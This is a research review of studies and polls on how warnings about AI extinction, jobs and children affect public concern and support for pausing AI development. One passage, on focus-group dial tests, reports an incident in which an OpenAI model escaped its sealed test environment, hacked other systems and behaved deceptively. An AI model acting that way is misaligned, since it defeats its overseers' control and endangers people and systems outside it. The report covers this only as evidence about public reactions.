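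Johanna's readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear. She tested only one article of each kind, so other differences in the writing could explain some of the results. She also warns that this was her first study of this type and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Vivid stories may raise concern slightly. In another early study, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or a chemical weapon. Half the stories followed one victim, and the others gave statistics about many. Concern rose after both kinds, but nobody read an unrelated story for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that rise the stories caused. The comparison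 between the two kinds is sound, and concern was only 0.06 points higher among people who read about a single victim. Ward and colleagues attribute this difference to vividness, because readers found those stories easier to picture.

It is hard to tell a victim's story about extinction, because it has no victims yet. But the most compelling story in the study was an invented one about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, so campaigners may not need a real case.

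The choice of argument may also matter. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey in which Americans read arguments for AI risk and estimated the danger. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as change coming too fast, raised the estimates most. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is a problem for campaigns that rely on lists of eminent signatories, though Wilson's readers responded about as well to a text on expert opinion as to most of the others. AI Impacts also included a control argument, and its average rating for how compelling people found it was in the same range as the real arguments' ratings, so many people may have been reacting to being given any argument at all.

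All of these studies tested whether extinction messages work and left open whether something else would work better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that nearer harms such as job losses move the public more than extinction does. They base this on a message test with 1,063 people.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics accept that these warnings frighten people and object to them for that reason. They argue that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. They also argue that such talk suits technology companies because it keeps attention on imagined future systems instead of the products they sell now.

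Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether extinction stories distract people from present harms. If they do, people who have just read such stories should rate present harms as less serious than the control group does. In the first experiment, extinction headlines instead slightly increased people's sense that AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third experiment, every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, including people who had just read about human extinction.

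One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. But they also rated those harms as more likely, and the third and largest experiment found no clear difference in either direction. The evidence suggests that a few extinction headlines don't make people care less about present harms.

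*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary by someone who takes extinction risk seriously, concludes that the claim about distraction from present risks "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones.

Her caution is justified, because the critics are worried about institutions as well as individuals. A survey participant can rate both dangers highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on facial recognition. Grant money and newspaper space are limited too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms less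 visible. Testing that argument would require tracking hearings, budgets and news coverage over time. A cheaper experiment could ask people to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk after reading about one of them.

### From worry to support for a policy

As Dario Amodei's example shows, someone can fear AI without supporting a pause, so it matters that several researchers asked about policy separately.

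In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory asked survey participants about a six-month pause by the laboratories and, failing that, a government moratorium, both of which the previous month's open letter had demanded. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI* reports that support for the laboratory pause rose from 24% to 39% after participants saw a news item, while opposition fell from 39% to 27%. Support for the moratorium rose from 22% to 35%. Participants also said they would be more likely to vote in a referendum on the question.

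With no control group, those increases are probably too large. They also combine the effect of hearing about the danger with the effect of hearing a case for a pause. Support for a laboratory pause was highest, at 54%, after the CNN interview with Russell and a CNBC item featuring the New York University professor Gary Marcus, both of whom argued for a pause. People who saw Fox News coverage became more concerned, but the Observatory found a fall in support for a pause in its Fox News survey. With only 50 people per item, a few changed answers could account for that fall.

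Attitudes to AI also changed much more than attitudes to regulation in a framing experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, 877 Americans read a mock news article about the risks of AI, and a control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition. On seven-point scales, the article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, education and daily life by 0.80 points, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. It also increased agreement by 0.31 points that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, an idea closer to a pause than federal regulation is.

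That experiment is only indirect evidence about extinction risk, because the article was about everyday harms such as surveillance and poorer schooling. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which they could not do in the control group. The remaining readers were unusually attentive, and this may have inflated both effects.

A passing mention of extinction may have very little effect. In March 2020, before ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed some of their 1,936 American participants a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it. People who saw the sentence averaged 2.41 and the control group 2.50, a difference that could easily be chance. The lowest average,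 2.22, came from people who saw the sentence together with pictures of Skynet and Ultron, two murderous AIs from films.

Johanna's experiment is the most useful for campaigners, because she asked a randomised sample about a six-month pause. The frightening article increased support for a pause more than the hopeful or mixed ones. Support was more likely among readers who felt more afraid and less likely among those who felt more hopeful. That is plausible, since someone who has just heard that researchers are making good progress has less reason to want them to stop.

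By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article did slightly better than the frightening one, though the gap could be chance. Johanna's analysis suggests that readers of the hopeful article were more convinced that regulation would work. She didn't assign those beliefs at random, so they may not have increased support, but it would make sense for a campaign to explain both how great the danger is and how its policy would reduce it.

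### How long the effect lasts

None of these researchers reports questioning the same people again weeks later. Kestin and Soares repeated their questions the same evening, and most of the others asked theirs straight after the reading. Georgiadis's study did not measure how long its effects lasted, but the summary cites earlier research in which about half of measured effects persisted. If that applies here, the rise of 6.8 points in the average extinction estimate would shrink to about 3.4, before subtracting any rise a control group would have shown.

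Repeated messages might make up for some of the fading. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment on political video creators, people who had watched for months still gave more to liberal causes in January. But the Harvard results suggest that each further message has less effect, since people who already knew a lot about the argument raised their estimates by only 3 points, a quarter as much as newcomers did.

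Newcomers may also be the most easily swayed by counterarguments. When AI Impacts paired each argument for AI risk with a counterargument, people tended to lower their estimates of the danger instead of raising them. A campaign's audience will eventually hear such counterarguments, at least from the companies. At Harvard, Kestin put objections to Soares for half an hour and estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. AI Impacts proposes testing something similar in writing, with a reply after each counterargument.

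## Do warnings about extinction or about jobs and children move more people?

In the main test of this question, Americans found short warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction. That is a reason for a campaign that wants the average voter's attention to talk about jobs and children, but it doesn't show that a message about jobs would win more supporters for a pause. Some campaigners think it would win fewer, because a person who joins to protect her job may be satisfied with a policy that doesn't restrict AI development.

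Most people on both sides of this dispute take extinction risk seriously but disagree about what to tell everyone else. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, two of the researchers behind the test, work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their co-authors came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

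### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians will regulate AI properly only if voters care about it, and that almost three years of prominent extinction warnings have not made voters care. Around 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that share has barely moved, but AI comes near the bottom when people rank public problems. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a similar gap in more recent polling, in which 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

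Trippenbach and colleagues blame this partly on how people react to thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview and self-esteem, so they play down or reject the message that reminded them. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss the warning.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. The Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares defend that book raised its estimates of the danger on average, and in Johanna's experiment the frightening article raised support for a pause the most. Trippenbach and colleagues' favourite example of an effective story, a teenager's suicide, also involves death. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that terror management theory applies to messages about AI.

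They also point out that people are bad at imagining exponential growth. In an old story, a ruler agrees to pay for a chessboard with one grain on the first square and twice as many on each square after that, without realising that the last square alone requires about nine quintillion grains. Even highly educated people who know about this bias underestimate exponential growth. If AI systems start to improve their successors, progress could speed up in the same way, and a forecast of superintelligence within a few years would sound absurd to most people.

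That probably makes extinction warnings harder to believe, but it should weaken many warnings about jobs too, because a claim that AI will replace most office workers within a few years also assumes very fast progress. The bias would favour messages about harm that has already happened, whatever the subject.

The last obstacle Trippenbach and colleagues describe is a lack of personal reference. People remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Most people have worried about losing a job, and any parent can imagine losing a child. The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which they count among the films that mobilised the public. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

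But people often care about dangers that they don't expect to affect them personally. In October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 Americans how worried they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society (*What's scaring people about AI?*). Of these, 43% were more worried about society and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves. The "World Guardians", one of the two groups that Trippenbach and colleagues consider easiest to mobilise, show the same pattern. They vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations, but feel that their own jobs are fairly safe.

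Campaigners may also be able to connect extinction risk to people's own lives. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which people used an AI tool to imagine how a policy risk would affect them personally, which made distant risks feel closer. Each experiment compared the tool with only one standard story, so a better story might have worked as well as the tool.

Trippenbach and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for both "AI regulation" and "AI suicide" then jumped. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and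 don't necessarily predict lasting engagement. People also search for news stories to find out what happened, and an argument about the future gives them less to look up. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a real event draws attention than that extinction is a weak subject.

### The test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

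The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed a participant four randomly chosen messages and asked which were the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions and so saw 60 messages, counting repeats. Since there were 18 different messages, each appeared about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample.

The simplest way to score a message is

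score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Suppose a message about jobs appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 1,225 times and the least compelling 525 times. Its score is (1,225 − 525) ÷ 3,500 = 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a message that people neither favour nor reject scores about 0. Researchers like this method because people who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks, which makes it hard to tell which is best.

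Jobs had the highest average score, and children also did very well. The three messages about children got similar scores, so the subject seems to work regardless of wording. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

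The result for weapons of mass destruction doesn't fit the psychological explanation well. Those weapons also bring death to mind, and few Americans have personal experience of them, yet they did better than existential risk. Perhaps people find a weapon easier to picture than a machine with its own aims, or more readily believe that a weapon could kill them.

MaxDiff scores measure how compelling each message is relative to the others, not how many people it would persuade. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" pick, so the scores across the 18 messages sum to zero, and if jobs score above zero, something else must score below it. If a message about jobs would persuade 40 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 30, both would be very effective, but extinction could still rank last. The ranking would look the same if the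 true figures were four and three people in 1,000.

An average score can also hide how many people like a message most. Suppose 30% of people who see one message choose it as the most compelling and 45% as the least, for a score of −0.15. A second message gets 20% and 10%, for a score of 0.10. The second message scores higher, but more people find the first most compelling. A politician who wants to avoid annoying anyone should use the second, but PauseAI might do better with the first because it needs a small number of very committed volunteers.

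The results also depend on only three sentences per theme. One mental health message, a short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A different set of extinction messages might likewise have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues call for more testing, partly because they could compare so few messages.

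### Do warnings about jobs lead to action?

Most importantly, people who choose a message in a survey may not act on it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, and offered them real Change.org petitions about automation and AI. About 43% said they would sign one, but about 3% did.

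Before asking about the petitions, Battiston and colleagues also randomly assigned people to read a fictional politician's statement or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. It increased the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no clear effect on whether people said they would sign a petition. A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views.

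This is the best available evidence on whether warnings about jobs lead to action, and it isn't encouraging. One reason may be that most people already believed what the statement said, since two-thirds of those who read no statement expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. An extinction warning would be news to more people, so it might change more minds, but Battiston and colleagues did not test one. They also could not match actual signatures to the statements people had read, so the result covers only what people said they would do.

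Focus groups suggest another reason. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A warning about jobs may therefore prompt someone to sign up for a course, which doesn't help a campaign.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a June 2026 study of British opinion, found the same resignation. It drew on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults and focus groups with 48 people. The researchers sorted the focus group participants into those who thought institutions could still act on AI and those who had given up, and looked at what each group talked about. People who talked about machines "outrunning us" tended to feel dread and exhaustion and to expect nothing from government. Those who complained that the rich and powerful were writing the rules, or that Britain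 depended on American companies, were more likely to demand action.

Diffusion concludes that "AI is taking your job" is a poor slogan because it gives listeners nobody to hold responsible. Its researchers say the same weakness explains why their message about existential risk did worse than one about dependence on American firms. They recommend naming the people responsible, then describing the harm, then offering a remedy that listeners can picture. Their account relies on what a few dozen people said in discussion, and people who already felt hopeless may have been drawn to talk about machines. The advice is still useful to campaigners, who can name companies and propose a treaty in an extinction warning just as easily as in a warning about jobs.

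### Tests that give extinction a better result

People seem to care about nearly every concern when they rate each one separately instead of choosing between them. Travis M. showed people descriptions of 16 possible concerns, one at a time, and asked them to rate each from 0 to 4. Fifteen averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, jobs came fourth, and handing more and more control to AI came seventh. Everything from fourth to fifteenth place scored about the same. A forced choice would have turned those small differences into a clear ranking. Travis M. measured worry, not willingness to act, so his results don't contradict the MaxDiff test, but they suggest that a concern can come last in such a test even if it worries people only slightly less than the others.

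A speaker can also combine near and distant harms. The research firm Engagious tested this approach in July and August 2026 with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The script began with present concerns such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with a list of regulations.

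In the first round, the script supported its warning about catastrophe by citing similar warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing it, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), people stopped seeing catastrophic risk as implausible fearmongering.

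Unlike the first script, the second also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. A few focus groups can't show how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story. Still, the improvement fits with the jump in searches after Adam Raine's death. People seem to respond to real events, and in October 2025 campaigners had fewer alarming incidents to describe than they do now.

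The Engagious results also suggest that a campaign for some AI regulations may not need to mention extinction. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. None of the six would halt AI development, however, so the finding doesn't show what a campaign for a pause needs. The closest evidence comes from some conservative men who feared that China would carry on if America restrained itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

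### The case for saying it plainly

Campaigners who put extinction first argue that people won't support a drastic policy unless they know the drastic reason for it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares calls milder messages "useless at best", because they draw attention away from the real problem. At worst, he thinks, listeners notice an inconsistency and become suspicious.

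Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had urged the drafters to say much more openly that AI could cause extinction. He believes politicians saw the bill as an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors, because people who really expected extinction would not ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares acknowledges that the episode fits both views.

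Soares offers his experience with the book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. But people who dislike a book can decline to endorse it, and Soares says most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly. His experience suggests that blunt warnings can impress well-informed people in private conversation, but it is weak evidence about voters.

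ControlAI, which sees the same "awareness gap" among the public as among legislators, also prefers to be blunt. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it has sponsored a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, also favors bluntness, based on his conversations with strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He says they want to hear more when he tells them "I think we might all die". But wanting to hear more takes much less commitment than writing to a legislator, and strangers who find him alarming may not tell him so.

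The reception of Jacob Coxon's extinction warning in September 2026 is evidence that the public can engage with the subject. Fortune (2026) notes that employees of leading AI companies had resigned over safety or issued mass warnings at least four times since 2023 without the same response. One difference was that Coxon's Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed the claim and added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. A MaxDiff test compares anonymous sentences, so it can't measure how much a credible speaker adds.

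The strongest argument for speaking plainly about extinction is that people who join a campaign over jobs or children may settle for something less than a pause. If workers demand protection from AI, a government could offer them retraining, higher unemployment benefits or a tax on robots. If parents demand it, a government could set a minimum age for chatbots. Each group might then stop campaigning while companies kept working towards superintelligence. Workers could even turn against a pause if it ended the boom in data centre construction and cost some of them their jobs. Someone who wants a pause because she fears extinction has no reason to accept any of those measures instead.

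Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this problem. They hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. But they warn that politicians might stop at age limits or symbolic bans, and that campaigners would have to deliberately link each harm to wider reform. Even if the strategy worked, it would produce safety standards rather than a pause. It should appeal to people who think standards are enough, but those who think only a pause will do need a further argument.

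*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, attacks groups that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. Ng strongly disagrees that AI will cause extinction, but says he respects people who sincerely believe it and say so. Opponents like Ng could easily accuse a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs of being dishonest. That accusation would be unfair to someone who is worried about both and says so.

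### PauseAI's jobs campaign

PauseAI has tried to use job loss to introduce people to extinction risk while being open about that risk. Around the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it told supporters, of the threat from AI, that "we must stare it in the face". In 2026 it began a campaign about work with a page titled *AI is not just coming for your job*. The page starts by telling lawyers, teachers, drivers and others that AI companies are trying to automate everything they do, and quotes OpenAI's stated aim of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It then calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg" and moves on to automated decisions about loans, bail and medical care, then to systems that nobody knows how to control, and finally to human extinction.

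PauseAI still demands a pause until developers can prove to independent evaluators that the most dangerous systems are safe. It says it isn't trying to save any one job. Its local groups are collecting stories from workers, parents and patients, meeting officials, and looking for allies among unions, student groups and parents' associations.

The page partly follows Diffusion's advice. Its headlines blame AI, which Diffusion warns against, but the text quickly names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and gives readers something to do. It also avoids the main danger of a campaign about jobs, because anyone who reads to the end learns what PauseAI wants and why, though people who sign up after reading only the top of the page may not.

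Recruiting people through other worries and bringing them round to extinction later may not bring in many people. One PauseAI organiser who once favoured this approach gave up on it after about a year. Their group had got its material shared with 80,000 members of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, and nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser came to think that extinction should be at the centre of everything their group does, even when a protest is about something narrower, such as a company breaking a promise. This is one person's account, and losing a job may worry more people than copyright does.

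da Rui and Fournes give another reason to keep the demand fixed even when the opening changes. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians notice a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Thousands of letters asking for one thing are hard to ignore, while the same number asking for retraining, copyright payments and a pause may look like several small complaints. A jobs campaign could bring PauseAI greater numbers at the cost of unity, and it has tried to limit that cost by sending everyone towards the same demand.

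### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To find out which approach wins more support for a pause, a researcher would have to assign people to messages at random and later count the actions they take. One group could read a plain warning about extinction, a second a warning about jobs, and a third a warning about children. A fourth could read PauseAI's sequence from jobs to extinction, and a fifth could read something unrelated. The four warnings should be equally long and well written, use several examples each, and end with the same call for a pause. Otherwise the results might reflect the quality of the writing.

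A month later, an organisation that seemed unconnected to the study would invite all the participants to write to their representative in support of a pause, and the researcher would count the letters sent. By then, the initial shock and any urge to be polite should have mostly worn off.

Such a study would need to be large, because few people act. If 3% of one group and 4% of another sent a letter, the researcher would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five groups, that would be more than 26,000 people. Detecting a difference between 3% and 5% would require about 1,500 people per group.

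The same study could test whether people won over by warnings about jobs or children would still back a pause if those problems were being addressed. The researcher could tell half of the people who had backed a pause that their government was about to fund retraining and restrict chatbots for children, then ask all the backers whether they still wanted one. If support fell much further among those who had read about jobs or children than among those who had read about extinction, Soares would have a strong case. If it held up equally well in every group, campaigners could open with whichever subject persuaded the most people.

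PauseAI could run a rough version of this test almost for free. Its website already has a tool for emailing politicians, so it could show visitors different opening pages at random and count the emails sent by each group. The results would be a poor guide to the general public because the site's visitors are unusually interested in AI, but they are also the people most likely to become PauseAI volunteers.

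## How many people want a pause, and how much does the question's wording matter?

Between about a fifth and two-thirds of Americans support a pause on more powerful AI, depending mainly on the other options pollsters offer. Most prefer a pause to no regulation, but when mandatory safety standards are an option, most choose those instead. Majorities also think that AI is developing too fast and that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. These views don't necessarily imply support for a pause, because a person can hold both and still prefer standards.

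### The same ban with two different alternatives

The AI Policy Institute, which studies American opinion on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Three of the questions were forced choices, in which respondents read descriptions of two approaches to regulation and had to pick one. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wordings.

The "No regulation" option would impose no new rules on companies that make AI and would leave users with all responsibility for illegal activity. The "Regulatory guardrails" option would require companies to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. The "Ban" option would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones. It is a pause despite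 its label, because it would end once more research had proved such systems safe.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails | 13% |

In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can show that they can control them.

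Both questions in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) described the ban as temporary, in almost identical words, and only the alternative changed. The ban lost to guardrails but beat no regulation. The paper calls the ban "outright" when discussing the loss and "explicitly temporary" when discussing the win, which could suggest that people were judging two different bans.

People can give all these answers without contradicting themselves. Imagine 100 voters ranking a ban, guardrails and no regulation. Twenty rank the ban first and guardrails second, 45 rank guardrails first and the ban second, and 35 rank the ban last. The ban would beat no regulation by 65 to 35 but lose to guardrails by 80 to 20.

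While 63% chose the ban over no regulation, only 21% chose it over guardrails. So at least 42% of the sample, or two-thirds of those who chose the ban in the first case, did not choose it in the second. Some of them may have been unsure, but for most the ban was probably a second choice. The pattern was similar in both parties. When the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation, support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans.

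The 82% is also consistent with this. That statement was about AI smarter than humans, whereas the ban would have stopped anything more powerful than the models of June 2026. The statement was also about what companies should do and did not mention making anything illegal. The guardrails were meant to stop AI from evading human control, so people who chose them could reasonably think they had already chosen to make companies control such systems.

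### Was it a fair choice?

A supporter of a pause could fairly object that the guardrails option assumes companies could prevent AI from escaping human control if the law required it. PauseAI thinks that may be impossible for systems smarter than people. If it is impossible, voters were comparing a ban with something that doesn't exist. Support for the ban might have been much higher if the question had mentioned that experts disagree about whether such guardrails would work. "Ban" and "illegal" also sound harsher than "guardrails".

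But the other question compared the ban with an alternative few people would defend, in which users bear all the responsibility and companies face no extra rules, whatever their product does. Neither question mentioned possible downsides of a ban, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but these three only describe the policies.

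The published questionnaire also lists the winning option second in all three pairings. If all respondents saw the options in that order, some may have chosen the second because they had just read it. That could hardly explain the 45-point gap between guardrails and the ban.

The institute asked voters parallel questions about data centres in their own community. A local ban won by 57% to 21% when the alternative was data centres with no special rules for AI, but lost by 38% to 47% when the alternative required guardrails on the data centres' AI systems. The local ban therefore kept two-thirds of its support, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third.

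This may be because AI guardrails do little about people's objections to data centres. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, and AI safety standards would change neither. By contrast, the guardrails in the question about more powerful AI were meant to address the danger that might lead someone to want a pause.

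Quinnipiac also found that offering a middle option limited support for a different ban. When it asked about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 38% wanted the federal government to ban them, 45% wanted it to require disclosure, and 11% wanted no regulation. Without the disclosure option, a large majority would probably have supported a ban.

### How other pollsters asked

A poll for the Future of Life Institute found much more support for a pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe.

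However, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. People rated each approach separately, and at least a third must have supported both, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they could have only one. Support for a pause in this poll was close to the 63% who chose the temporary ban over no regulation, perhaps because people who judge a pause by itself compare it with doing nothing.

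Another question in the same poll is better evidence of support for the Future of Life Institute's own demand. It asked how companies should develop "superhuman AI", roughly what campaigners call superintelligence, and 64% of adults said that companies should never develop it or should do so only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. The 64% includes the 30% who said never. The survey also asked people to weigh the benefits of such AI, like ending disease, and its risks, like human extinction. If those questions came first, the participants had thought about the subject more than most voters have.

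In September 2026, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*). As with guardrails, many people who fear AI seem to prefer a policy short of a halt when one is offered.

Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development more often than about a pause, and their results on speed agree closely. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63%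 for February, even though Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Pollsters get similar answers when they ask about a slowdown itself. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred slowing it down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, more than half of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

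None of these results amounts to support for a pause. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want a pause, but may instead want slower development, safety tests, help for workers who lose their jobs, or more time to get used to AI.

### Why people agree to so much

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, perhaps to be polite or because they haven't thought about it. This tendency, called agreement bias, inflates support for any proposal when the choices are "agree" and "disagree", and it can lead the same person to endorse conflicting proposals.

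Suppose a share *a* of people would agree with anything, and a share *p* of everyone else really holds the view. A pollster would then find

observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*.

Eighty-two percent of people agree that companies should control smarter-than-human AI before building it, but some of them may agree with any statement. If 20% of people would agree with anything, about 78% of the rest hold this view. That share would fall to half only if 64% of people would agree with anything. So agreement bias probably exaggerates this majority without creating it.

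The bias may matter more for people who know little about AI. Bryson Gillette tested participants on what AI can already do. Among the 15% who scored lowest, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but 39% supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. The supporters of each approach may have been different people, but some participants could well have said yes to both.

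Questions that leave out a proposal's downsides probably inflate support more. When the AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, without giving any counterarguments, 82% to 86% agreed. When it presented both supporters' and critics' arguments for eight other proposals, support ranged from 55% to 71%. The questions also differed in substance, so the counterarguments may not explain the whole gap. A pollster could measure their effect by reading everyone the same proposal and giving the arguments to only half of them.

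Asking people to rate goals separately causes a similar problem, because they don't have to choose between them. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But about half also said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). These ratings don't show whether a person who considers both human control and competition with China very important would support a pause if it helped one and harmed the other.

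Losing ground to China is the most important drawback of a pause that pollsters leave out. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, so many Americans might see a pause by their country alone as giving up a race it was already losing.

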